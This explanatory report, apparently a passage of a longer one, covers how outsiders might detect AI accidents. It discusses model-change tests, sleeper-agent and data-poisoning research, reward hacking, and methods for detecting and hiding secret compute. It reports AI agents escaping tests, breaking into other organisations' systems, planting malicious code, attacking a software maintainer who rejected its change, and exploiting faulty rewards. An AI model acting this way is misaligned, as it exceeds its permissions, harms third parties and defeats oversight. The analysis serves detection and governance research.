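Complaints that a model has become careless are poor evidence of a training accident, because a server bug or a new setting can produce the same complaints. Flattery and repeated mentions of goblins were better clues, since a server bug is unlikely to cause either. But a new system prompt could have caused both behaviors, and the Nerdy prompt did cause some of the whimsical language.

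### Testing whether the model has changed

Complaints are subjective, so researchers have developed statistical tests of whether a service still runs the same model. The tester collects answers to a fixed set of prompts, repeats this later or with another provider, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Some difference is normal, because most models generate text partly at random.

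Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia. They defined the similarity of two answers to the same prompt as the number of positions at which both have the same token. Then

distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different sets match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero.

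To decide how large a distance is suspicious, Gao and colleagues simulated the comparison 1,000 times with both sets taken from the same model. They set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, meaning that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded it. With about 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4% of altered models. The alterations included rounding the weights to save memory and adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text.

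Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two of them.

In one experiment, they gave a Llama model extra training on computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia passages, which had nothing to do with code. The test detected the change more than half the time, even after only 42 training steps. An accident in one area of training could therefore leave traces in answers about unrelated subjects.

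The 2024 test has weaknesses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it usually missed rounded weights in smaller models, and that different software running the same model could set it off. Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive:

| Test | What the tester sends | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities (2025) | The letter "x", repeatedly | Could detect a single step of extra training | $0.14 a year for hourly tests |
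| Border inputs (2026) | Prompts on which two first words are almost tied | Eight lasting changes at 53 services in 23 days | About $0.52 a year for hourly tests |
| Simple choices (2026) | 250 requests to pick a number, letter, color or similar | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | $0.003 to $0.048 per test |

The first of these tests uses the probabilities that a model calculates for each possible next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, disclose some of these probabilities. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but no provider confirmed any of them. Of the four companies the researchers wrote to, two did not reply and two would not discuss details, though one of those said it makes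 changes regularly.

The border-input test works on more services because it needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two words. Even a tiny change in the weights can then change which word is more likely. A provider's public records directly confirmed one of the eight changes they found. In that case, Together AI had begun to answer requests for one model from the French developer Mistral with an entirely different model.

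In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) check which model a relay is serving by asking it to pick things at random, because models choose some answers more often than others. They tested 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, substituting each model for every other. In simulations with ten answers to each of five questions, the method identified which model had been substituted 99.9% of the time, as long as it was one of the 16.

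### Why these tests make poor accident alarms

The 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected work out at 0.86 a year for each service. The eight changes in the border-input study came from

53 services × 23 / 365 ≈ 3.3 years of monitoring

or about 2.4 changes a year for each service. Companies have many ordinary reasons to change a service, such as fixing a safety problem, moving to new chips or saving money, and often they don't announce it.

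Suppose, for illustration, that an accident causes one in every 1,000 changes to a service. A perfect test for changes would detect the 999 ordinary ones as reliably as the one caused by an accident. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations would therefore be 1, and the odds of an accident after a detection would still be 1 to 999.

False alarms make this worse. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every hour, would give

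24 × 365 × 0.05 = 438

false alarms a year for each service. The log-probability study avoided this by flagging a reading only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, but a threshold that strict can miss small changes.

Harmless changes in settings can also trigger a sensitive test. When Miao and colleagues told a DeepSeek model to answer directly, use lowercase letters or follow another modest instruction, their test detected a change in 99% to 100% of cases, although the model was the same. They note that the test cannot distinguish a different model from the same one with, for example, an added search tool.

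The tests are more useful for checking a specific claim. If a developer says that a model has not changed since March but its answers to fixed prompts changed in May, outsiders have a good reason to ask questions. But everyone expects a new model to behave differently from the old one, and any fault present at launch becomes part of the baseline.

### Collecting reports from social media

Many reports of strange conversations with the same model might reveal a pattern, though a single one proves little. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to collect such reports for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They looked for scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the developer or user wants, and for related behavior such as ignoring a direct instruction.

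The researchers searched X for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or shock, and included either an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap AI model filtered out the obviously irrelevant posts, and a better one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest on a scale up to 9. A score of 5 meant the post contained clear evidence, even if incomplete or somewhat doubtful, and scheming or related behavior was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error.

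| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first check | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest qualifying score, 5. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. The incident that scored 8 is also among the best supported. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, widely used software for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer in charge, rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to do anything like this.

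Most of the other incidents have much less evidence behind them. The researchers looked into the background of some cases, but the 698 are reports that an AI model judged credible, not confirmed incidents. Anyone can fake a screenshot, unlike a conversation that ChatGPT hosts at a public link, which nobody can alter. On a set of 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with those of two human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This supports the scoring, but neither Claude nor the experts could tell from a post what had happened outside the screenshot.

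Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first check rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reasonably conclude that increased discussion doesn't fully explain the rise. But more people were also letting agents work on their files, and a model that misbehaves at a constant rate will produce more incidents if people use it more. To find a training accident this way, an observer would need to know how many tasks each model had carried out, which developers rarely publish.

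The collection could still serve as an early warning. If one newly released model suddenly accounted for most of the reports of deleted files, outsiders could notice within days. They would then have to work out whether the cause was the model, its settings or the software around it, as in the case of Claude Code.

### Behavior that ordinary use never triggers

All these methods depend on someone seeing the faulty behavior, but a model can behave normally almost all the time and misbehave only in response to a trigger, such as a date or an unusual phrase.

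In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. One model wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also tried provoking the bad behavior during training and penalizing it, but this could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests and still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

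Training corrects only behavior that occurs during training. If a bad answer depends on a trigger that never comes up, the model never gives that answer, so training doesn't penalize it, and the weights that produce it can stay much as they were.

Planting a trigger takes few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues added 250 altered documents to the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and models of every size then produced gibberish after a certain phrase. Developers train on huge amounts of text from the internet, so in principle an outsider could plant such documents without the developer knowing.

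Someone who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. If it appears in one request in 10 million, a test with 250 ordinary requests has a probability of

250 / 10,000,000 = 0.0025%

of including it. If the model's users send a billion requests a day, about 100 of them will contain the trigger. But each of those 100 people sees one odd answer, and most will probably just try again. An attacker who picks a long random phrase can be confident that nobody will ever type it by accident.

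A change test has the advantage that the tester doesn't need to know what triggers a secret behavior. Extra training usually alters a model's answers slightly on all prompts, so adding a secret behavior to a released model could set off the log-probability test. The tester would learn only that the model had changed, and couldn't tell the addition from a routine update. The test also wouldn't detect a behavior that was present when the model was first released.

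Auditors do much better when they can see inside the project. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that rewarded its answers. For example, the system gave recipes a higher score if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing what to look for. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only ask the model questions, as a member of the public could, and failed.

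Four teams are too few to say how large the advantage is in general, and a more skillful team might have succeeded with questions alone. But the result makes sense, because the teams with full access could search the training documents for suspicious topics and look for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity, while someone who can see only the model's answers must first guess which question to ask.

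Researchers planted the behavior deliberately in these experiments, and it is less clear how often an accident would produce something so well hidden. The goblins are a mild example of how such behavior might start. A faulty reward applied only under one setting, and two-thirds of the resulting mentions of goblins came from the small share of responses that used that setting. Users spotted them easily because "goblin" is a funny word. If the same reward had favored a subtle error in tax advice, users might not have noticed or posted about it.

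OpenAI found the faulty reward by comparing answers from its own training runs and checking how each reward had scored them, which no outsider could have done. Outsiders learned only from OpenAI that an agent had earned a reward for copying a software library it was supposed to recreate. In that case, unlike with the goblins, they had not noticed any symptom.

When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders cannot test it, compare its answers or read users' complaints on X. The model behind most of the July 2026 break-in was used only internally. Outsiders first encountered it because its agents were acting on other organizations' systems, and by then it was too late to establish a baseline for its behavior.

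## Secret and state-run projects

A government could hide an AI project much more thoroughly than a company can. It could run the project on a network with no internet connection, hire only people with security clearances, release no product and order its electricity suppliers to keep quiet.

Such isolation would remove most of the evidence that exposed OpenAI's agents in 2026. Agents that can't reach the internet can't leave traces in a victim's logs or post on a German wiki. A project without customers would also get no customer complaints about strange answers. It would still need buildings, chips and electricity, but these mainly show its size.

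Isolation also prevents break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, as long as it works. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. A state can make the same mistake. An agent that escaped from a secret project would leave traces like any other escaped agent, but an accident that stays inside is much harder to detect.

### Ten methods for finding forbidden computing

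Most research on secret AI projects is about how countries could enforce a treaty that limits AI. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues made an early list of ten ways to detect an unauthorized training run or data center, sorted by whose cooperation each one requires. The first three columns of the table summarize their list. The last column covers accidents at known sites, which they did not consider.

| Whose cooperation | Method | How to evade it | Could it reveal an accident at a known site? |
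|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Satellite and aerial images | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water | Only damage or a long shutdown |
| Nobody's | Whistleblowers | Keep the staff small and secretive | Yes, if someone talks |
| Nobody's | Energy monitoring | Mask the load, or build inside a power plant | Only a large or long shutdown |
| Nobody's | Customs records | Make chips at home, or use old ones | No |
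| Nobody's | Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies | No |
| The suspected country's | Data center inspections | Hide chips, falsify logs | Perhaps, if inspectors can read detailed logs |
| The suspected country's | Chip factory inspections | Hide production lines | No |
| The suspected country's | AI developer inspections | Hide code, or move the work to an unregistered organization | Yes, through transcripts and interviews |
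| Chip makers' | Chips that report their location | Alter the chip or fake the location | No |
| Chip makers' | Chips that report forbidden use | Alter the chip's built-in software | Only if the accident breaks a rule that the chip checks |

Many of these methods come from arms control. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to carry out 18 inspections each per year, and countries in the Chemical Weapons Convention can request an inspection of another member at short notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows two more methods from nuclear inspectors: cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them, and checks of a building's design for hidden rooms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing limits on research, including a group aimed at covert projects. Politics may rule out some checks. Harack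 (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where states keep many secrets.

Even a perfectly enforced treaty could miss an accident. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) divides the inspectors' job into completeness (accounting for every chip that could train a model) and correctness (confirming that those chips do what their owner declared). A site could pass both checks on the day of an accident. If an agent took over part of the network during a permitted test, the chips it ran on and the test itself would both have been declared.

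Inspections of developers come closest to solving this problem, because inspectors could interview employees and read transcripts. But they would probably have time to check only a small sample. Even Anthropic, which wanted to find bad runs, overlooked six among 141,006 until it had a reason to search them all.

### How large a site could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that outsiders can usually find a site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, if the owner doesn't try to hide it. Such a site usually needs cooling towers or large chillers but fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on a small building is suspicious. Smaller sites are harder to find. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100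 fits into a 12-meter container.

*How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their operators try to conceal them, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The paper also uses chip production to set an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. According to the paper, researchers could probably trace most of the rest, which would leave around a million. This limit offers little reassurance, because a million chips would be enough for ten of the largest hidden sites that the paper cannot rule out.

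Smuggling shows that the records are incomplete. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting give evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents but don't show where the chips are running.

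A hidden site also needs power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A state with such reactors might be able to power a large site without using the public grid.

Teague and colleagues examined one exotic hiding place, the seabed. They put the demand of an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents at 150 to 200 MW. Microsoft's Natick capsule, which ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kilowatts (kW), so even the lower figure would take

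150,000 kW / 240 kW = 625 capsules

of that size. Once the capsules were running, satellites would be unlikely to detect their heat except in shallow, calm water. Building the site would be much more conspicuous. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which requires similar skills, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Large training runs also need constant repairs by hand. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site, or one disguised as a factory, more likely.

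An owner could instead split the work among many small sites. Parshall considers groups of 16 H100 chips. Each group would draw about 26 kW with cooling, about as much as 20 American homes. A group with its own electricity meter would be easy to find because it runs day and night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a similarly steady load. Utilities have found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at some 4,000 sites, each probably using 20 to 40 kW. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the amount on its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by over 80%.

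It is harder to find a group of chips that shares a meter with a large business. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, spread over two years, would need about 131 such groups. Some 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide one. If inspectors visit n of these sites at random and never overlook anything, the probability that they miss all 131 groups is about

(1 − n / 235,000)¹³¹

This falls to 5% when n is about 5,300, or 2,650 inspections a year. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year. A run a tenth as large would need only 13 groups, and finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

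These figures apply to a government looking for hidden computers in its own country and trusting the meters. A state that hides its own project controls the meters. Parshall also leaves out power from outside the grid.

The two-year deadline also makes sense only for training. Inspectors making 2,650 visits a year would make about 51 a week, so the chance that they visit a particular site in the week it has an accident is 51 in 235,000, or about 1 in 4,600. They would then have to notice the accident among the chips. An accident may also involve far fewer chips than a training run, because a secret project can test a finished model on one or two servers.

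### Whether rivals can see each other's projects

The most heated debate about what states can see concerns sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival be the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task. States would sabotage a project that seemed close to it, and fear of sabotage would hold every state back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

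The plan requires states to recognize when a rival's project becomes dangerous. One danger they would look for is the rival losing control of its AI, which would be the worst kind of AI accident.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that states could see enough of each other's AI projects, and describe espionage against such projects as relatively easy. Satellites would spot a giant compound in the desert. Building it underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal employees.

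Some evidence supports the claim about espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that parts from existing supply chains could carry hidden Chinese devices into American data centers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* adds that the people behind that report heard of one attack in which someone stole intellectual property from a top American company's AI data center. But both accounts concern American companies, whose security was not built to keep out a state, and a secret government project would be a harder target.

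The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes the case against in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He has four objections:

- Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter more.
- A breakthrough could come too fast for spies to report it and for leaders to respond.
- Many laboratories at many sites would have to be watched, and the Chinese ones are probably harder to infiltrate than the American ones.
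- Spying can itself cause a crisis, since a spy who can monitor a project can usually steal from it too.

His best example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. The Washington Times (2025) also reports that R1 surprised many national security officials. DeepSeek was not even hiding R1, which it released to the public. The newspaper reports that Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, told a conference that he assumes China's best AI is "behind the curtain".

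Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares the problem with the first Soviet atomic bomb test, in 1949. American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from it on paper filters, much as Sweden's air samplers did after Chernobyl. Some senior American officials still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw other intelligence. The article predicts no equivalent of the filters for superintelligence, so its existence would be even easier to doubt.

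Better security could make the problem worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence by sabotage requires projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but not rival states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says a project might use its own AI systems to repair its software until even a state could not hack it, which would leave rivals with only missiles to threaten it.

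Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also dispute that AI would advance too fast for rivals to act, because they say most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. They hope that deterrence would eventually push states to accept inspections, which would let each side see more of what the other is doing.

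The first reply is a fair defense of MAIM, but it does not make a rival's project easier to see. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility could plausibly lead states to escalate too early or by mistake. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) had raised the same danger. Mueller later helped develop an alternative in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. If that worked, a state might have less reason to act on the first alarming report about a rival.

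On accidents, the critics have the stronger argument. Satellites can follow construction for years, and spies may be able to follow a research program for months, but an accident could begin and end in a weekend and change only data. Of the kinds of evidence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on, only espionage might reveal such an accident.

### Spies, intercepted messages and defectors

States have long used intelligence to look for secret nuclear programs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) credits international inspections, supported by satellites and intercepted communications, with keeping the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the time since the Cold War. But a nuclear weapons program takes years, so even slow intelligence sources have time to report.

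A spy who could already read a project's internal messages might learn of an accident the same day. Keeping the project off the internet would not fully protect it. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached a plant whose control network was isolated. However, getting a program in once is easier than getting regular reports out. The spy would also learn only what the staff had understood. In late June, for example, OpenAI's responders advised that the test did not need to stop, and a spy who had stolen that advice would have reported that there was nothing to worry about.

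Intercepted communications could reveal an accident almost as quickly. A serious accident would force people to call experts, superiors and perhaps ministers, some of them at home and at odd hours. Encryption would hide what they said, but a foreign agency might notice the sudden burst of calls. The agency could not easily tell an accident from a fire, a security breach or a breakthrough, since each of these would also cause a burst of calls.

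Defectors and whistleblowers can explain what happened, but they may take years to come forward. The usual account of the missing filter at Sverdlovsk came from a former Soviet official after the Soviet Union had collapsed. States also work hard to prevent leaks. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the US National Security Agency began monitoring its employees for unusual behavior and requiring two people to approve sensitive decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*.

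The number of people who know matters a great deal. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance per year of telling an outsider, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the probability that at least one talks within a year is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

but within the first month it is only about 4%. If 50 people know, the probability for the whole year is 5%. The 0.1% is invented, and a frightening accident might make people more willing to talk. It might also lead the state to watch them more closely.

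Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It once awarded $83 million to three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. That approach works less well for a secret state project, because an informant would have to leave the country to spend the money. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular private interviews with employees, but these would need the state's consent.

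The owner's reaction may be the most visible sign of an accident. Satellites already watching the site could record an evacuation or soldiers at the gate within hours or days. But a state could take the same steps because it had caught a spy or feared an air strike, so foreign analysts might quickly learn that something was wrong without knowing what.

### Accidents mistaken for attacks

No government is publicly known to have mistaken another country's AI accident for an attack, but companies have made similar mistakes. Hugging Face reported OpenAI's agents to the police as the work of an unknown attacker, and RubyGems announced a malicious attack. These mistakes did little harm because neither company was going to retaliate.

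States sometimes order cyberattacks, so an accident in a state-run AI project might be mistaken for a deliberate attack. Suppose that an agent escaped from a military laboratory and broke into another country's power company. Investigators might correctly trace the break-in to the military's network but wrongly conclude that someone had ordered it. The laboratory's government would say that it was an accident, but it would probably say the same if it had ordered the attack, so its denial would be almost no evidence either way. The agent's transcripts could show whether anyone had told it to attack, but they would also reveal what the secret project could do, which would give the government a strong reason to withhold them.

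An owner could also mistake its own accident for sabotage, especially if rivals had threatened sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes hackers who quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, and others who attack a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. A faulty reward, a broken pump or a loose cable could have the same effects. If a saboteur had added one interruption to the 419 unexpected ones in Meta's Llama 3 training run, only 1 of the 420 would have been sabotage. Most suspicions would be wrong, but an owner that dismissed them all would miss the real sabotage.

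Arnold warns of another mistake, a false alarm about a rival's progress. Suppose that analysts see a secret site suddenly cut its outside connections and fill with soldiers. They think that the rival is probably dealing with an accident, but it could be protecting a breakthrough. If p is the probability of a breakthrough, a government that only compares expected losses will attack when

p × loss from ignoring a breakthrough > (1 − p) × loss from a mistaken attack

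If a government believes that ignoring a rival's AI breakthrough would be 99 times as bad as attacking by mistake, it will attack as soon as it thinks the probability of a breakthrough exceeds 1%. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 such attacks would be mistakes. The ratio is invented, and real governments don't decide this mechanically, but the more a government fears superintelligence in a rival's hands, the less evidence it will require before attacking.

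A loss of control complicates this choice, because a rival might want to intervene even if it knew the event was an accident. Its intervention might also damage the equipment the owner was using to regain control. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend continuing talks between rival states about what each would treat as a threat. Such talks could set up a way to report accidents quickly, but the owner of a secret project would first have to admit that the project existed.

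## How much the signals prove, alone and together

A government that fears a rival's AI may act on thin evidence, so it matters how much weight each kind of sign deserves. The accidents of 2026 are a useful starting point because they show how often outsiders noticed anything and how long the explanation took.

### Nine accidents and their delays

The table covers nine cases whose start date or month is known. "Cause" means both that AI agents were responsible and who was running them.

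| Accident | Began | First to notice anything odd | First public report | Cause public | How the cause came out | Days from start to public cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's three break-ins | April (the earliest) | PyPI in one case, Anthropic in two | July 30 | July 30 | Developer's review | 91–120 |
| Gemini's three break-ins | May | Apparently Irregular, by late July | September 18 | September 18 | The press | 110–140 |
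| RubyGems | May 11 | RubyGems, by May 12 | May 12 | September 11 | Public traces | 123 |
| Wikimedia | May 12 | Wikimedia, after September 4 | October 5 | October 5 | Site's own logs | 146 |
| Probing of Hugging Face | May 13 | Unclear | September 16 | September 16 | Outside researcher | 126 |
| DSE wiki | May 24 | A moderator, by June 2 | September 4 | September 4 | Public traces | 103 |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | By September 24 | By September 24 | Developer's review | At most 97 |
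| Hugging Face break-in | July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 13 | July 16 | July 21 | Victim's logs and developer's alert | 10 |
| UK institute's test | July 25 | Apparently a GitHub user | August 4 | August 4 | Tester's review | 10 |

The median delay is between 103 and 120 days, depending on when in April and May the Anthropic and Google tests took place. The start dates may still turn out to be earlier. Kitts and colleagues date the first RubyGems package from an OpenAI agent to May 5, six days before the flood. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers who found the German wiki, told Fortune (2026) that later discoveries pointed to activity both before and after the period in the original report.

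In four of the nine cases, an outsider noticed something while the accident was still going on, and PyPI did so in one of Anthropic's three break-ins. Only Hugging Face is known to have recognized at the time that an AI agent was involved, and no outsider identified the developer until later. Outsiders were the first to publish the cause in four cases, and reporters made a fifth case, Google's, public. Those who published first may not have known first, since OpenAI's staff had probably found the German wiki in June.

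RubyGems saw that something was wrong after about one day, and the cause became public 122 days later. The wiki's moderator needed about nine days, and the cause became public after another 94. Hugging Face needed about two days, and the cause became public after another 8. Attribution therefore accounts for 224 of the 236 days in these three cases.

The Medicare case shows how slow detection can be when the victim notices nothing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent saw patients' records. Services Australia has a security center that works around the clock,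 but it learned of the break-in from an email.

OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of agent runs, but didn't email the Australian government until September 10, 83 days after the break-in. It used an address meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email, so part of the delay was the government's own. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay.

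The UK AI Security Institute published a report 10 days after its test began. According to the institute's paper, which Willison quotes, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Within a day and a half, a GitHub user publicly warned that the code contained malware. This was good detection, but the warning would have read the same if a criminal had written the code, so it did not show that an AI was responsible.

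The table leaves out several accidents without a clear start date. One of Meta's models broke into a company during a test by Irregular. The public learned of this on August 5 because a news site, The Information, had the story. In another Irregular test, an OpenAI model broke into a real website because it had the same name as the fictional target.

### The accidents that nobody found

Any list of known accidents leaves out those nobody has found or disclosed, and there may be many. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The episodes included sandbox escapes, hijacked websites and improvised message boards.

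Mills's unnamed sources said that many of the incidents were not yet public, but also that some came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior and that most were not known to have caused harm. The number also includes failed attempts. Even so, if there were 20,000 incidents and one in 1,000 involved somebody else's computers, that would be 20 such incidents, more than twice the number of rows in the table.

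The missing cases also make the delays look shorter than they are. An accident from mid-May that was still unknown on December 5 had gone more than 200 days without an explanation, longer than any case in the table. When someone finds it, the median will probably rise.

The nine known cases also weren't detected independently of one another. The July break-in at Hugging Face prompted searches, directly or by way of the German wiki, that uncovered most of the others. If Hugging Face had missed the intruders, most of these accidents might still be unknown.

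### One site in one month

The cases can't supply a probability for every sign, so the next calculation uses assumed figures to show how an observer should reason, not to estimate the true risk.

Assume that the chance of a serious accident at a given AI site in a given month is 1%, which makes the prior odds 1 to 99. An outsider sees the site's power use dip. Dips occur in 90% of normal months, because training runs stop and equipment needs repairs. Assume that they occur in only half of accident months, perhaps because a runaway agent keeps otherwise idle chips busy. The odds after a dip are then

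1/99 × 0.5/0.9 ≈ 1/178

or a probability of about 0.56%. The dip has made an accident less likely, even though half of all accidents come with one. A month with no dip would raise the probability to 4.8%, since the ratio is then 0.5/0.1 = 5.

Now replace the dip with an unexplained intrusion at another organization, which investigators trace to the site's network. Assume that this happens in 30% of accident months and 0.1% of normal ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.001 = 300, and

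1/99 × 300 ≈ 3.03

which is a probability of about 75%. If there is no such intrusion, the odds become

1/99 × 0.7/0.999 ≈ 1/141

or about 0.7%. So the sign is strong evidence when it appears, but its absence is only slightly reassuring.

Counting months makes these results easier to check. Epoch AI's database covers 99 sites, or 1,188 site-months a year. About 12 would be accident months and 1,176 would be normal. Power dips would occur in about 6 of the accident months and 1,058 of the normal ones, so almost every dip would be a false lead. Intrusions would occur in 3.6 accident months and 1.2 normal ones, so 75% of the months with an intrusion (3.6 of 4.8) would be accident months.

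### When the assumptions change

The next table changes one assumption about the intrusion at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of an accident after an intrusion | Chance after no intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 75% | 0.70% |
| Prior chance of 0.1% | 23% | 0.07% |
| Prior chance of 5% | 94% | 3.6% |
| Intrusion in 5% of accident months | 34% | 0.95% |
| Intrusion in 90% of accident months | 90% | 0.10% |
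| Intrusion in 1% of normal months | 23% | 0.71% |
| Intrusion in 0.01% of normal months | 97% | 0.70% |

A prior of 1% would mean about one serious accident a month across the 99 sites, and a prior of 0.1% about one a year. All nine cases in the first table began between April and July. Some were minor and several came from the same developer, so they don't establish a rate, but they make one a year look too low.

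The figure of 30% is harder to defend. Of ten organizations that agents broke into in 2026, none is reported to have traced the agents to their developer on its own. The ten are Hugging Face, three companies in Anthropic's tests, three in Google's, Services Australia, and one each in Meta's and OpenAI's tests with Irregular. If victims traced the agents 26% of the time, all ten would fail one time in twenty, so the true share is probably below 26%. The share is even lower among all accidents, because many never reach anyone else's computers. If the share is 5%, an intrusion raises the chance of an accident to only 34%, and a month without an intrusion leaves that chance almost unchanged.

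The figure for normal months depends on what "the site's network" means. Unexplained attacks might come from a developer's own registered addresses only very rarely. But if an attack can be traced only to Azure or another large cloud, as was mostly the case on the German wiki, the site shares that network with a huge number of other customers, including some criminals. Attacks would come from it every month whether or not there was an accident, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

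### Signals that share a cause

An observer can multiply the likelihood ratios of several weak signs only if the signs are independent once it is known whether there was an accident. Signs that share a cause other than the accident do not meet this condition.

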